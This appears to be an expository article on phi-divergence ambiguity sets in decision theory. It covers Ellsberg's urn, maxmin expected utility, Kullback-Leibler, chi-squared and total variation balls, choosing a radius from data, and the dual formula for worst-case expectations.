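# Divergence-based ambiguity sets: phi-divergence balls and the contamination model around a reference belief

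## Sets of probabilities around a reference belief

A divergence-based ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions close to one chosen distribution, the reference belief. A divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, determines which distributions count as close. Economists and statisticians use these sets to model a decision maker who has a probability distribution but does not fully trust it. The decision maker calculates an option's expected payoff under every distribution in the set and judges the option by the lowest one.

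The usual theory of choice under uncertainty uses only one probability distribution. Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard form in 1954, with a list of axioms about choices between bets. Anyone whose choices obey the axioms acts as if they assign a probability to every event and maximise expected utility. The economist Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that numerical probabilities apply to some kinds of uncertainty but not others. But if everyone chooses as Savage's axioms require, it is hard to see how Knight's distinction affects their choices.

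### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not choose this way and, on reflection, do not want to. In the best-known one, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The unknown probability of drawing black, λ, can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chooser first picks between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

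| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | λ | 0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1 − λ | 1/3 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg reported that a very frequent response was to prefer I to II and IV to III. No single probability distribution fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the chooser's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring I to II requires r > b, but preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and hence b > r. This contradiction remains whatever the size of the prize. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a payoff that two bets share in some event should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same as each other on yellow, as do III and IV, and the two choices differ only in that shared payoff.

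Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, many of them from fellow theorists, so his evidence could not show how common the pattern is. Laboratory experiments over the next two decades found it to be frequent and systematic. Unlike most laboratory subjects, though, his respondents had reflected on their choices. Some, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms and stood by those choices after thinking it over.

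These people may be comparing the lowest chance of winning compatible with the facts about the urn. As the last column of the table shows, the chooser knows the chance of winning under I and IV but not under II and III. Someone who goes by the lowest possible chance will choose I over II (1/3 against 0) and IV over III (2/3 against 1/3). Looking only at the worst outcome would not explain these choices, since all four bets can pay either $0 or $100.

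### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this way of choosing an axiomatic foundation; the published version followed in 1989. Their rule assigns to an option f the value

V(f) = min over Q in C of E_Q[u(f)],

where C is a set of probability distributions, u is a utility function and E_Q is the expectation under Q. C is the ambiguity set, also called the set of priors, and V(f) is the worst-case expectation. (Below, payoffs are already in units of utility, so u drops out. On an infinite state space the beliefs in a set may approach the lowest value without any of them reaching it, and the minimum then becomes an infimum.)

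Two axioms matter most. Savage-style theories assume that someone who prefers f to g will still do so after both are mixed with any third option h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same in every state, because other mixtures can act as a hedge. Suppose that after a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the bet was on black or on yellow. The chance of winning is now half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow, although either bet alone might have had no chance of winning. Mixing two uncertain options can therefore remove uncertainty, which gives a reason to reverse a ranking that is absent when mixing with a sure payoff. The second axiom, uncertainty aversion, is that if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

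A person's choices satisfy the two axioms and some more routine requirements (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that are better in every state) exactly when the formula above represents those choices for some utility function and some closed, convex set C. Convex means that C contains every mixture of its members. C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect their result to Abraham Wald's older rule in statistics, which is to minimise the largest expected loss when no prior distribution is available. On that reading, C contains the distributions that are possible in the statistical problem and need not describe anyone's state of mind.

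An obvious complaint is that the rule counts bad possibilities twice. Ellsberg put it in the mouth of an exasperated follower of Savage: a best estimate already gives the bad cases their proper weight, so "don't fiddle around with it, use it." His imagined respondent answers that the estimate rests on very little, and that looking at the worst reasonable expectation leads to actions whose value does not depend much on which distribution is right. I find it telling

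 that Ellsberg himself stopped short of the pure maxmin rule. To go by the worst expectation alone, he thought, would throw away probability judgments for which there is evidence. He proposed to weigh it against the expectation under a best estimate:

ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff over the reasonable distributions),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Take equal chances for the three colours as the estimate, count $100 as 6 units and set ρ = 1/4. The four bets then score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, and the choices are again I and IV.

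This compromise is itself a maxmin rule over a smaller set. Mixing one quarter of the best estimate with three quarters of any reasonable distribution gives a probability of black between 1/12 and 7/12, instead of between 0 and 2/3. The lowest expected payoffs over that range equal Ellsberg's four scores. Greater confidence in the estimate shrinks the set around it. The contamination model has the same form, except that it allows mixing with any distribution that assigns probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P.

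### What the reference belief stands for

The maxmin theorem guarantees that some set C exists, but it does not determine how large C is or single out any member as its centre, so anyone who wants to compute something has to specify the set. In the urn example the known facts determine it, but in most problems we have one fairly good distribution, P, and a general doubt about it. A natural choice is then the set of every Q whose divergence from P is at most some radius η. For the usual divergences, a radius of zero leaves only P and gives ordinary expected utility.

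P can stand for quite different things. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, start from a baseline prior, a distribution over statistical models that the decision maker uses without full confidence. They want decisions that perform well under nearby priors too, and minimising over those priors gives a lower bound on performance. The bound is only as good as the radius, of course: if the right distribution lies outside the set, the guarantee lapses. (They also study a softer version, in which distant priors stay available but incur a penalty that grows with the divergence.)

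In auction theory, P is often the belief of someone other than the person facing ambiguity. In *Auction design with ambiguity*, Baik and Hwang (2021) consider a seller who has the single belief P about how much each bidder values an object, while each bidder, unsure about the rival's valuation, holds the whole ball around P. They allow P to be the true distribution of valuations or a focal point from which the bidders' beliefs differ, a reading they credit to *Optimal auctions with ambiguity* by Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006). If P is the true distribution, planning for the worst case makes the bidders more cautious than they need to be. If P is only the seller's opinion, both sides may be wrong, and the results depend on how their beliefs differ.

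One drawback of building the set around P is that a phi-divergence ball (phi-divergences average a convex function of the likelihood ratio, defined below) cannot by itself explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn example. If P gives the three colours equal chances, the ball treats them alike, so bets I and II have the same worst case. Moving the centre does not help, because the lowest probability that such a ball gives to an event depends only on the event's probability under P, and never falls as that probability rises. The ball includes distributions that give red a probability other than one third, even though exactly a third of the balls in the urn are red. Recovering Ellsberg's choices requires adding that fact as a separate restriction. Phi-divergence balls suit doubt about the whole of P, or comparisons between people who trust P to different degrees.

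### Reweighting four states

An example with four states is enough for most of the mathematics. Each state has probability 1/4 under P, and an option pays 0, 4, 6 and 10 in them, so its expected payoff under P is 5. A more pessimistic belief Q gives the states probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expected payoff under Q is 3.4.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
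| P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio dQ/dP | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Payoff averaged over {1,2} and {3,4} | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The likelihood ratio dQ/dP is each state's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Its average under P is 1, since Q's probabilities add up to 1. The expected payoff under Q equals the average under P of the payoff times this ratio. Here that is (0 + 4.8 + 4.8 + 4)/4 = 3.4, as before. On a continuous state space, where single states have probability zero, dQ/dP is the function whose P-integral over any event equals the Q-probability of that event.

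Such a function exists only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, which means that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Every distribution on the four states satisfies this condition because P gives each state positive probability. If there were a fifth state with probability zero under P, a belief that gave it probability 0.01 would violate the condition, since no factor turns 0 into 0.01. Absolute continuity is not symmetric. For example, the belief (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but P is not absolutely continuous with respect to that belief.

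Baik and Hwang require every belief Q at a finite divergence from P to satisfy Q ≪ P, because observing an event that is possible under Q but impossible under P would distinguish the two with certainty. The decision maker's set can therefore include beliefs that make P's unlikely events much more likely, but none that give positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P.

### Coarser information

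A sigma-algebra is a collection of events that contains the whole state space and is closed under complements and countable unions. Someone can, in principle, find out whether each of these events has occurred. With finitely many states, a sigma-algebra amounts to a partition of the states into non-overlapping cells. The finest partition of the four states has four cells and generates all 16 possible events. The partition {1,2}, {3,4} generates only four events: the empty event, {1,2}, {3,4} and the whole space. These four are all among the 16, so they form a sub-sigma-algebra, denoted E, which represents less detailed information.

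Restricting a belief to E means keeping its probabilities for the events in E and dropping the rest. P becomes (0.5, 0.5) on the two cells and Q becomes (0.7, 0.3). The likelihood ratio of Q to P is then 1.4 on the first cell and 0.6 on the second.

The matching operation on payoffs is conditional expectation. E_P[f | E] is the payoff schedule that is constant on each cell and equals the P-average of f there. For the payoffs 0, 4, 6, 10 it gives 2, 2, 8, 8, with the same mean of 5. In general, E_P[f | E] is the function that depends only on information in E and has the same P-integral as f over every event in E. The averages depend on the belief used. Under Q, the average over {1,2} is 1.2/0.7, about 1.71, and the average over {3,4} is 2.2/0.3, about 7.33.

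Because of that dependence, the phrase "conditioning on a sub-sigma-algebra" can mislead when there is more than one belief. It can mean averaging payoffs over the coarser information or restricting beliefs to it. At that point nobody has learned anything, both cells remain possible, and the option still has one overall value. Baik and Hwang use conditioning in this sense when they replace a bidder's payoffs with their averages over the events of winning and losing.

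The phrase can also mean updating after learning which cell occurred. If the news is {1,2}, Bayes' rule turns P into (1/2, 1/2) on states 1 and 2, and Q into (4/7, 3/7). States 3 and 4 get probability zero, and the option has a separate value for each piece of news. Applying Bayes' rule to every member of the set is called prior-by-prior updating. It matters when choices are made over several dates, the setting to which Epstein and Schneider (2003) extended the maxmin model.

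With P alone, the two operations give the same numbers. The averages 2 and 8 are also the expected payoffs after learning the cell, and weighting them by P gives back 5. With Q, the results differ. Averaging by P and then weighting the cells by Q gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. Updating Q gives 1.71 and 7.33, and weighting those by Q returns the original 3.4. The 0.4 difference arises because Q puts more weight than P on the lower payoffs within each cell, which updating preserves and averaging by P removes.

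## How a phi-divergence defines a set of beliefs

The belief Q in the four-state example multiplies P's equal probabilities by 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Whether it belongs to the ambiguity set depends on how far these factors are from 1. A phi-divergence measures this by applying a convex function, phi, to each factor and averaging the results under P:

D(Q‖P) = ∫ phi(dQ/dP) dP if Q ≪ P, and D(Q‖P) = ∞ if not.

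With finitely many states, the integral is the sum of p_i · phi(q_i/p_i), where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of state i under P and Q. The divergence ball of radius η contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ η. Imre Csiszár introduced this family of divergences in 1963, and S. M. Ali and S. D. Silvey arrived at it independently in 1966.

Four choices of phi show most of the possible behaviour. The last column gives the divergence of Q from P in the example. All logarithms are natural.

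| Divergence | phi(t) | Average over the four states | D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | t log t | (0.752 + 0.219 − 0.179 − 0.367)/4 | 0.106 |
| Total variation | ∣t − 1∣/2 | (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/4 | 0.2 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36)/4 | 0.2 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | −log t | (−0.470 − 0.182 + 0.223 + 0.916)/4 | 0.122 |

Total variation, the easiest to interpret, is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under Q and P. Here the difference is largest for the event {1,2}, which has probability 0.7 under Q and 0.5 under P. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio, as Baik and Hwang point out. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, is the average of log(dQ/dP) under Q. Taking −log t instead swaps the roles of P and Q, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q.

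Names for phi-divergences vary between papers, so it is safer to check the function than the name. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, call −log t the Burg entropy but list several papers that call it "Kullback-Leibler". They call (t − 1)² the modified chi-squared distance, whereas Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it Pearson's.

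### Why phi is convex and phi(1) is zero

If Q equals P, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is phi(1), so phi(1) = 0 puts P at distance zero from itself. No belief has a negative distance, because phi is convex. The likelihood ratio averages to 1 under P, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so D(Q‖P) ≥ phi(1) = 0. Convexity of phi also makes the ball convex, as the maxmin theorem requires of an ambiguity set.

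For P to be the only belief at distance zero, phi must also bend at 1, which these two conditions do not guarantee. Suppose that phi is 0 for every t up to some cap above 1 and infinite beyond it. The ball then contains every belief that gives no event more than the cap times its probability under P, regardless of η. Love and Bayraksan use functions that take only the values 0 and ∞ to recover conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance that averages the worst outcomes.

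Different functions can also define the same divergence. Adding c(t − 1) to phi, for any constant c, doesn't change the divergence, because t − 1 averages to zero under P. So t log t and t log t − t + 1 give the same ball. The second function is never negative, which makes some proofs easier.

### States with probability zero

When Q gives probability zero to a state that has positive probability p under P, the likelihood ratio there is 0 and the state contributes p · phi(0) to the divergence, where phi(0) is the limit of phi(t) as t falls to 0. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, t log t tends to 0, so the usual convention is 0 log 0 = 0, and Q can give the state probability zero while the divergence stays finite. For the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, −log t grows without limit, so a ball of any finite radius excludes every belief that gives probability zero to a state possible under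 P. A state with probability zero under both beliefs contributes nothing.

The definition above excludes every Q that gives positive probability to a state that is impossible under P. Kuhn and colleagues start from a more general definition, in which a state with probability zero under P and q under Q contributes q times the limit of phi(t)/t as t grows. That limit is infinite for t log t and (t − 1)², so both definitions exclude such a Q. The limit is 1/2 for total variation and 0 for −log t. Suppose a belief takes 1% of the probability from the four states, in proportion to their probabilities under P, and moves it to a fifth state that is impossible under P. Its general divergence from P is 0.01 under total variation and −log 0.99, or about 0.01, under −log t. Kuhn and colleagues call the ball "restricted" if it adds the requirement Q ≪ P. Baik and Hwang use restricted balls, as do the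 calculations below unless they mention the general definition.

Love and Bayraksan sort divergences by these two limits. A divergence can "suppress" a state if phi(0) is finite, and it can "pop" one into existence if phi(t)/t stays bounded:

| | Can give zero to a state possible under P | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Can give weight to a state impossible under P (general definition)** | Total variation | Reverse Kullback-Leibler |
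| **Cannot** | Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared | (t − 1) log t |

They advise against divergences that suppress states when P comes from high-quality observations, because those states occurred. If the data are poor, or P comes from opinion, they think allowing suppression may improve robustness. Under the maxmin rule, suppression mostly affects the good states, because minimizing the expected payoff moves probability away from high payoffs. In a large enough Kullback-Leibler ball, the worst-case belief can give the best outcome zero probability.

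### The balls on a triangle

With three states, we can draw every belief as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents certainty that a particular state will occur, and each edge contains the beliefs that rule out one state. Let P be the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The total variation ball is a regular hexagon. Moving probability η from one state to another gives its six corners, such as (0.433, 0.233, 0.333) for η = 0.1. The chi-squared ball is a circle, because the divergence equals three times the sum of the squared differences from 1/3.

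The two Kullback-Leibler balls are nearly circular when small. As they grow, they bulge towards the triangle's corners and become rounded triangles, because raising one state's probability gives a smaller divergence than lowering it by the same amount. Raising it by 0.2, taken equally from the other two, gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.084, while lowering it by 0.2 gives 0.105. For −log t the difference is larger, 0.081 against 0.131. For the hexagon and the circle, raising and lowering give the same divergence.

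| Ball around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Shape | Radius at which it reaches the edges | Radius at which it contains the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Hexagon | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chi-squared | Circle | 1/2 | 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Rounded triangle | log(3/2) ≈ 0.405 | log 3 ≈ 1.099 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | Rounded triangle | never | never |

These shapes hold until the ball meets an edge of the simplex, which cuts it off. If P moves away from the centre, the total variation hexagon moves with it and keeps its size. The chi-squared circle becomes an ellipse, because a chi-squared ball lets a state's probability p change by at most √(η p(1 − p)). With η = 0.04, this limit is 0.094 for a state with p = 1/3 and 0.044 for one with p = 0.05. Under total variation, an error of four percentage points counts the same whether the state was likely or unlikely, which is a substantive assumption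 about what the decision maker doubts.

### Rare events

The differences between the balls are greatest for events that are very unlikely under P. Suppose a belief raises an event's probability from p to q. It does so at the lowest divergence by multiplying every state in the event by q/p and every other state by (1 − q)/(1 − p), because uneven factors would only increase the average of a convex function. The divergence is then

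p · phi(q/p) + (1 − p) · phi((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to η and solving for q gives the highest probability that any belief in the ball assigns to the event. The table gives the results for η = 0.1.

| Ball of radius 0.1 | Highest probability if p = 0.01 | Highest probability if p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | 0.128 | 0.095 |
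| Kullback-Leibler | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| Chi-squared | 0.041 | 0.0003 |

Under total variation and −log t, an event with a reference probability of one in a million can have a probability of nearly one in ten, and making it rarer still would hardly change this. When the reference probability p is tiny, putting probability q on the event adds about q times phi(t)/t to the divergence, where t = q/p. For these two divergences, phi(t)/t stays bounded as t grows, so the amount added stays limited however small p is. For t log t, phi(t)/t grows without limit, but only as fast as log t. For (t − 1)², it grows roughly in proportion to t.

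We can bound the total probability that Q gives to states whose probability it multiplies by more than K. If we choose the version of phi that is never negative, phi(t)/t increases for t above 1, so the likelihood ratio in each of these states is at most K/phi(K) times phi of that ratio. Averaging under P then gives a bound of ηK/phi(K). For K = 100 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.001 for chi-squared and 0.028 for Kullback-Leibler, and raising K pushes both towards zero. For total variation, the bound never falls below 2η.

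### When a worst-case belief exists

With finitely many states, each of these balls is closed and bounded, so some belief in it attains the lowest expected payoff. With infinitely many states, there may be no such belief. Weak compactness prevents this failure. A ball is weakly compact if every sequence of beliefs in it has a subsequence that converges to a belief in the ball, in the sense that the expected value of every bounded continuous payoff converges.

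Kuhn and colleagues prove that the ball is weakly compact if phi grows faster than linearly, meaning that phi(t)/t increases without limit. P gives almost no probability to what lies outside a large enough bounded region, so by the control over rare events, every belief in the ball gives little probability to it too. Probability therefore cannot drift off to infinity along a sequence of beliefs in the ball.

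When phi grows linearly, some of the probability can escape to infinity within a phi-divergence ball. Let P be a normal distribution, and for each n, form a belief by scaling P down by a tenth and placing the removed probability on values above n. Each of these beliefs is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of P. As n increases, this tenth moves beyond every bound, so the beliefs do not converge to any probability distribution.

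Many payoffs in economics are discontinuous. For example, a bidder's payoff jumps where the rival's valuation becomes high enough to win. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes that when phi grows faster than linearly, the ball is compact in a stronger sense, which covers every bounded measurable payoff, continuous or not. A Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball therefore contains a worst-case belief for any such payoff. If a payoff has no lower bound, however, even a Kullback-Leibler ball may not contain one.

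Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, give an example in which the existence of a worst-case belief depends on the radius η. The state r lies between 0 and 1, P has density 2r, and the payoff is r, so the expected payoff under P is 2/3. The divergence uses −log t. A worst-case belief exists for radii up to log 2 − 1/2, about 0.193. At that radius it is the uniform distribution, with an expected payoff of 1/2. For larger radii the infimum of the expected payoff is e^−(η + 1/2), and no belief in the ball attains it. At η = 0.5 the infimum is 0.368. Beliefs approach it by spreading about 74% of the probability uniformly and concentrating the other 26% in an ever shorter interval next to 0. With total variation in place of −log t, no worst-case belief exists at any positive radius, since moving the displaced probability closer to 0 always lowers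 the expected payoff.

Requiring Q ≪ P causes part of the trouble here. If 0 were one of the states and the general definition applied, a belief could put the 26% exactly on 0 and attain the infimum. More generally, *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against P^c* (2026) proves that, under the general definition, every limit of beliefs in the ball is also in the ball, for every closed convex phi and on any complete separable metric space. On a closed and bounded interval, no probability can be lost in the limit, so even the total variation ball is weakly compact under the general definition.

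When no belief attains the infimum, the ranking of options is unaffected, since it depends only on the infimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem allows finitely additive probabilities, a wider class in which a minimum always exists. The lack of a worst case does matter for arguments that use a worst-case belief, and for anyone who wants to know which scenario to guard against. Csiszár and Breuer partly remedy this by showing that beliefs which nearly attain the infimum cluster around one particular function, though that function may not be a probability density.

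### Why radii are not comparable

The size of the ball at a given radius depends on phi. If the reference belief gives each of three states probability 1/3, a radius of 0.1 allows one state's probability to rise from 0.333 to 0.433 under total variation, 0.482 under chi-squared, 0.552 under Kullback-Leibler and 0.556 under phi(t) = −log t.

For beliefs near P there is a simple conversion, provided that phi is smooth at 1. Expand phi(t) around t = 1. The constant term is zero, and the linear term averages to zero under P. What remains is

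D(Q‖P) ≈ (phi''(1)/2) × the chi-squared divergence of Q from P.

The second derivative phi''(1) is 1 for both t log t and −log t, and 2 for (t − 1)². A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 should therefore resemble a chi-squared ball of radius 0.2. On the triangle, the chi-squared ball lets one state's probability reach 0.544, close to the 0.552 above for the Kullback-Leibler ball. For the four-state Q, whose chi-squared divergence is 0.2, the approximation gives 0.1 for both Kullback-Leibler divergences, and the true values are 0.106 and 0.122.

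The match does not extend to large reweightings, so no single conversion factor fits both moderate and extreme changes. For the one-in-a-million event, the chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 allows a probability of up to 0.00045, while the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 allows up to 0.012, about 27 times as much.

Total variation has a corner at t = 1, where phi has no second derivative, so the expansion is unavailable. Pinsker's inequality supplies a one-way comparison instead:

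total variation ≤ √(Kullback-Leibler/2).

To see why, merge the states to which Q gives more probability than P does into one group, and the remaining states into another. Merging leaves total variation unchanged and cannot raise the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let the first group have probability p under P and q under Q. As functions of q, the two-group Kullback-Leibler divergence and 2(q − p)² are both zero and have zero slope at q = p. The second derivative of the divergence is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is at least 4, while that of 2(q − p)² is exactly 4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(q − p)², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality.

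By this inequality, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 fits inside a total variation ball of radius √0.05, about 0.224. Total variation does not, in general, bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Raising a one-in-a-million event to a probability of 0.1 changes total variation by just under 0.1 but gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 1.06, and starting from rarer events can make the divergence arbitrarily large.

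### Choosing the radius from data

If P is an estimate, statistics can supply a radius. Suppose there are m possible outcomes and P records their observed frequencies in n independent draws from an unknown true distribution. A common choice is

η = phi''(1) · χ²(m−1, 1−α) / (2n),

where χ²(m−1, 1−α) is the value that a chi-squared random variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − α. For large n, the ball then contains the true distribution with probability of about 1 − α. The formula follows from the local approximation: n times the chi-squared divergence of the truth from the observed frequencies behaves like a chi-squared variable, and phi''(1)/2 converts the result to other divergences. Ben-Tal and co-authors proposed this radius for robust optimisation in 2013, and recent work such as Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent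 Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, still uses it.

With four outcomes, 100 draws and α = 0.05, the chi-squared value is 7.815. The radius is 7.815/200, about 0.039, for both the Kullback-Leibler divergence and −log t. The chi-squared radius is twice as large, 0.078. If each outcome has occurred 25 times, any one outcome's probability can lie between about 0.137 and 0.377 in the Kullback-Leibler ball. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for one outcome runs from 0.165 to 0.335. The ball's range is wider because the ball has to cover all four probabilities at once.

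For total variation, phi''(1) does not exist. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report Jiang and Guan's radius of √(χ²(m−1, 1−α)/n). In the example, this is 0.28 for phi(t) = ∣t − 1∣, or 0.14 for the phi(t) = ∣t − 1∣/2 used here. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the Kullback-Leibler ball gives the same radius.

For −log t, Kuhn and colleagues also describe a likelihood interpretation of the radius η. The ball consists of the distributions that make the observed data at least e^−(nη) times as likely as the observed frequencies do. With n = 100 and η = 0.039, that threshold is about 2%.

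Often a decision maker needs a reliable lower bound on the expected payoff of only one option, and a smaller ball can provide it. Rahimian and Mehrotra report that one degree of freedom is then enough, with the value χ²(1, 1−2α) for a one-sided bound. This replaces 7.815 with 2.706 and cuts the Kullback-Leibler radius from 0.039 to about 0.014. The smaller ball will often exclude the true distribution and still give a valid bound.

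The formula relies on large samples and can fail badly when some outcomes are rare. Suppose one outcome has a true probability of 0.01. In 100 draws, it fails to appear 37% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, so every belief in the Kullback-Leibler ball gives it zero probability, and the ball excludes the true distribution, whatever its radius. A nominal 95% ball therefore contains the true distribution at most 63% of the time. The general version of the −log t ball avoids this problem because it can include beliefs that give unseen outcomes positive probability.

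If the true distribution is continuous, no Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies can contain it, because the frequencies put all their weight on finitely many points, each of which has probability zero under the truth. One has to group the outcomes into bins or smooth the estimate first. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (2023) replaces the large-sample formula for the radius with simulation. It draws random probability vectors, computes a divergence-based quantity for each, and takes the required radius from the sorted results.

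### When P is a judgment

This calculation does not automatically apply when P expresses someone's opinion. The 95% describes how often a procedure succeeds over repeated samples, and an opinion has no sample size n. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that a wrong guess of the central distribution can make the confidence level meaningless. Baik and Hwang's model likewise gives no evidence for calling the bidders' ball a 95% set if P is only a focal point for their beliefs.

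One can still solve the formula for the number of observations that would justify a given radius. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 with four outcomes corresponds to about 39 observations. Dividing the same situation into 20 outcomes raises that number to about 151, even though the person's doubt may not have changed. In Baik and Hwang's auctions, valuations can take any value in an interval, so there is no finite m to put into the formula.

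It seems better to ask about particular events. Someone who thinks an event has probability 0.5, but would take 0.4 seriously, needs a Kullback-Leibler radius of at least 0.020, by the two-group formula given earlier. That radius also lets an event with probability 0.01 under P rise to about 0.036. If that seems too high while 0.4 for the first event seems right, no η fits both judgments, and the person needs a different phi. The 2019 paper on chance constraints proposes another test, based on decisions. It looks for an ordinary problem that takes P as correct, limits the probability of a bad outcome, and has the same optimal value as the robust problem. The radius then corresponds to a degree of caution that the decision maker may find easier to judge.

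## Finding the worst-case expectation inside a ball

We can find the lowest expected payoff in a ball of positive radius by searching over only two numbers, even though the ball contains infinitely many beliefs and, with many states, each belief is a long list of probabilities.

Write π for the option's payoff, which varies with the state, and L for the likelihood ratio dQ/dP. The task is to choose L ≥ 0 so as to

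minimize E_P[πL] subject to E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[phi(L)] ≤ η.

Without the two constraints, we could choose L in each state separately. Lagrange multipliers make this possible by replacing each constraint with a price. Let θ ≥ 0 be the price of divergence and μ the price of probability. The new objective is

E_P[πL] + θ(E_P[phi(L)] − η) + μ(1 − E_P[L]) = μ − θη + E_P[(π − μ)L + θ phi(L)].

For a belief in the ball, the θ term is zero or negative and the μ term is zero, so the new objective is at most the expected payoff. The minimum of the new objective over all L ≥ 0 is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case expectation for any θ and μ.

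That minimum is easy to find, because each state now contributes its own term. In a state with payoff π we minimize (π − μ)t + θ phi(t) over t ≥ 0. The answer involves the convex conjugate of phi,

phi*(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of {st − phi(t)},

which is the most by which a line of slope s through the origin rises above phi. The minimum is −θ phi*((μ − π)/θ). Averaging over the states and taking the best of the lower bounds gives the dual formula:

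inf over the ball of E_Q[π] = sup over θ ≥ 0 and μ of { μ − θη − θ E_P[phi*((μ − π)/θ)] }.

The only expectation on the right is under P. (At θ = 0 the last term counts as 0 if the payoff is never below μ, and as infinite otherwise, so the bound is then the lowest payoff.)

### When the formula is exact

So far the right-hand side is only a lower bound. Equality follows from convexity if some belief lies strictly inside the ball, and P does whenever η > 0. For finitely many states, *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) proves equality for every convex, lower semicontinuous phi with phi(1) = 0, if P gives each state positive probability. Phi need not be differentiable, so the result covers total variation. For infinitely many states, *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) solves the problem for strictly convex phi and any payoff with a finite expectation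 under P. The formula above and this last result both apply to balls that require Q ≪ P. Under the general definition, payoffs in states with zero probability under P can matter too, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn and colleagues) gives a separate duality theorem for that case.

The best θ and μ also determine the worst-case belief. Where phi* is differentiable, the likelihood ratio in each state is the slope of phi* at s = (μ − π)/θ. Since phi* is convex, states with lower payoffs have higher ratios. The choice of μ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and when θ is positive, the divergence is exactly η.

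| Divergence | phi*(s) | Likelihood ratio in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | e^s − 1 | e^s |
| Chi-squared | s + s²/4 if s ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | 1 + s/2, or 0 if that is negative |
| Total variation | −1/2 if s < −1/2, s up to 1/2, then ∞ | 0 if s < −1/2, 1 between −1/2 and 1/2, above 1 only at s = 1/2 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | −log(1 − s) if s < 1, otherwise ∞ | 1/(1 − s) |

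The table uses the versions of phi that are never negative, such as t log t − t + 1.

### Kullback-Leibler: exponential tilting

With phi*(s) = e^s − 1, setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives E_P[exp((μ − π)/θ)] = 1, or μ = −θ log E_P[exp(−π/θ)]. The conjugate term then averages to zero, and one number remains:

worst-case expectation = sup over θ > 0 of { −θ log E_P[exp(−π/θ)] − θη }.

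*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2023) derives the same expression for costs, with the signs reversed. In finance it is called entropic value at risk, and Csiszár and Breuer cite Ahmadi-Javid's view that it is easier to compute than other measures of its kind. Fixing θ in advance, instead of η, gives the penalty version of the problem.

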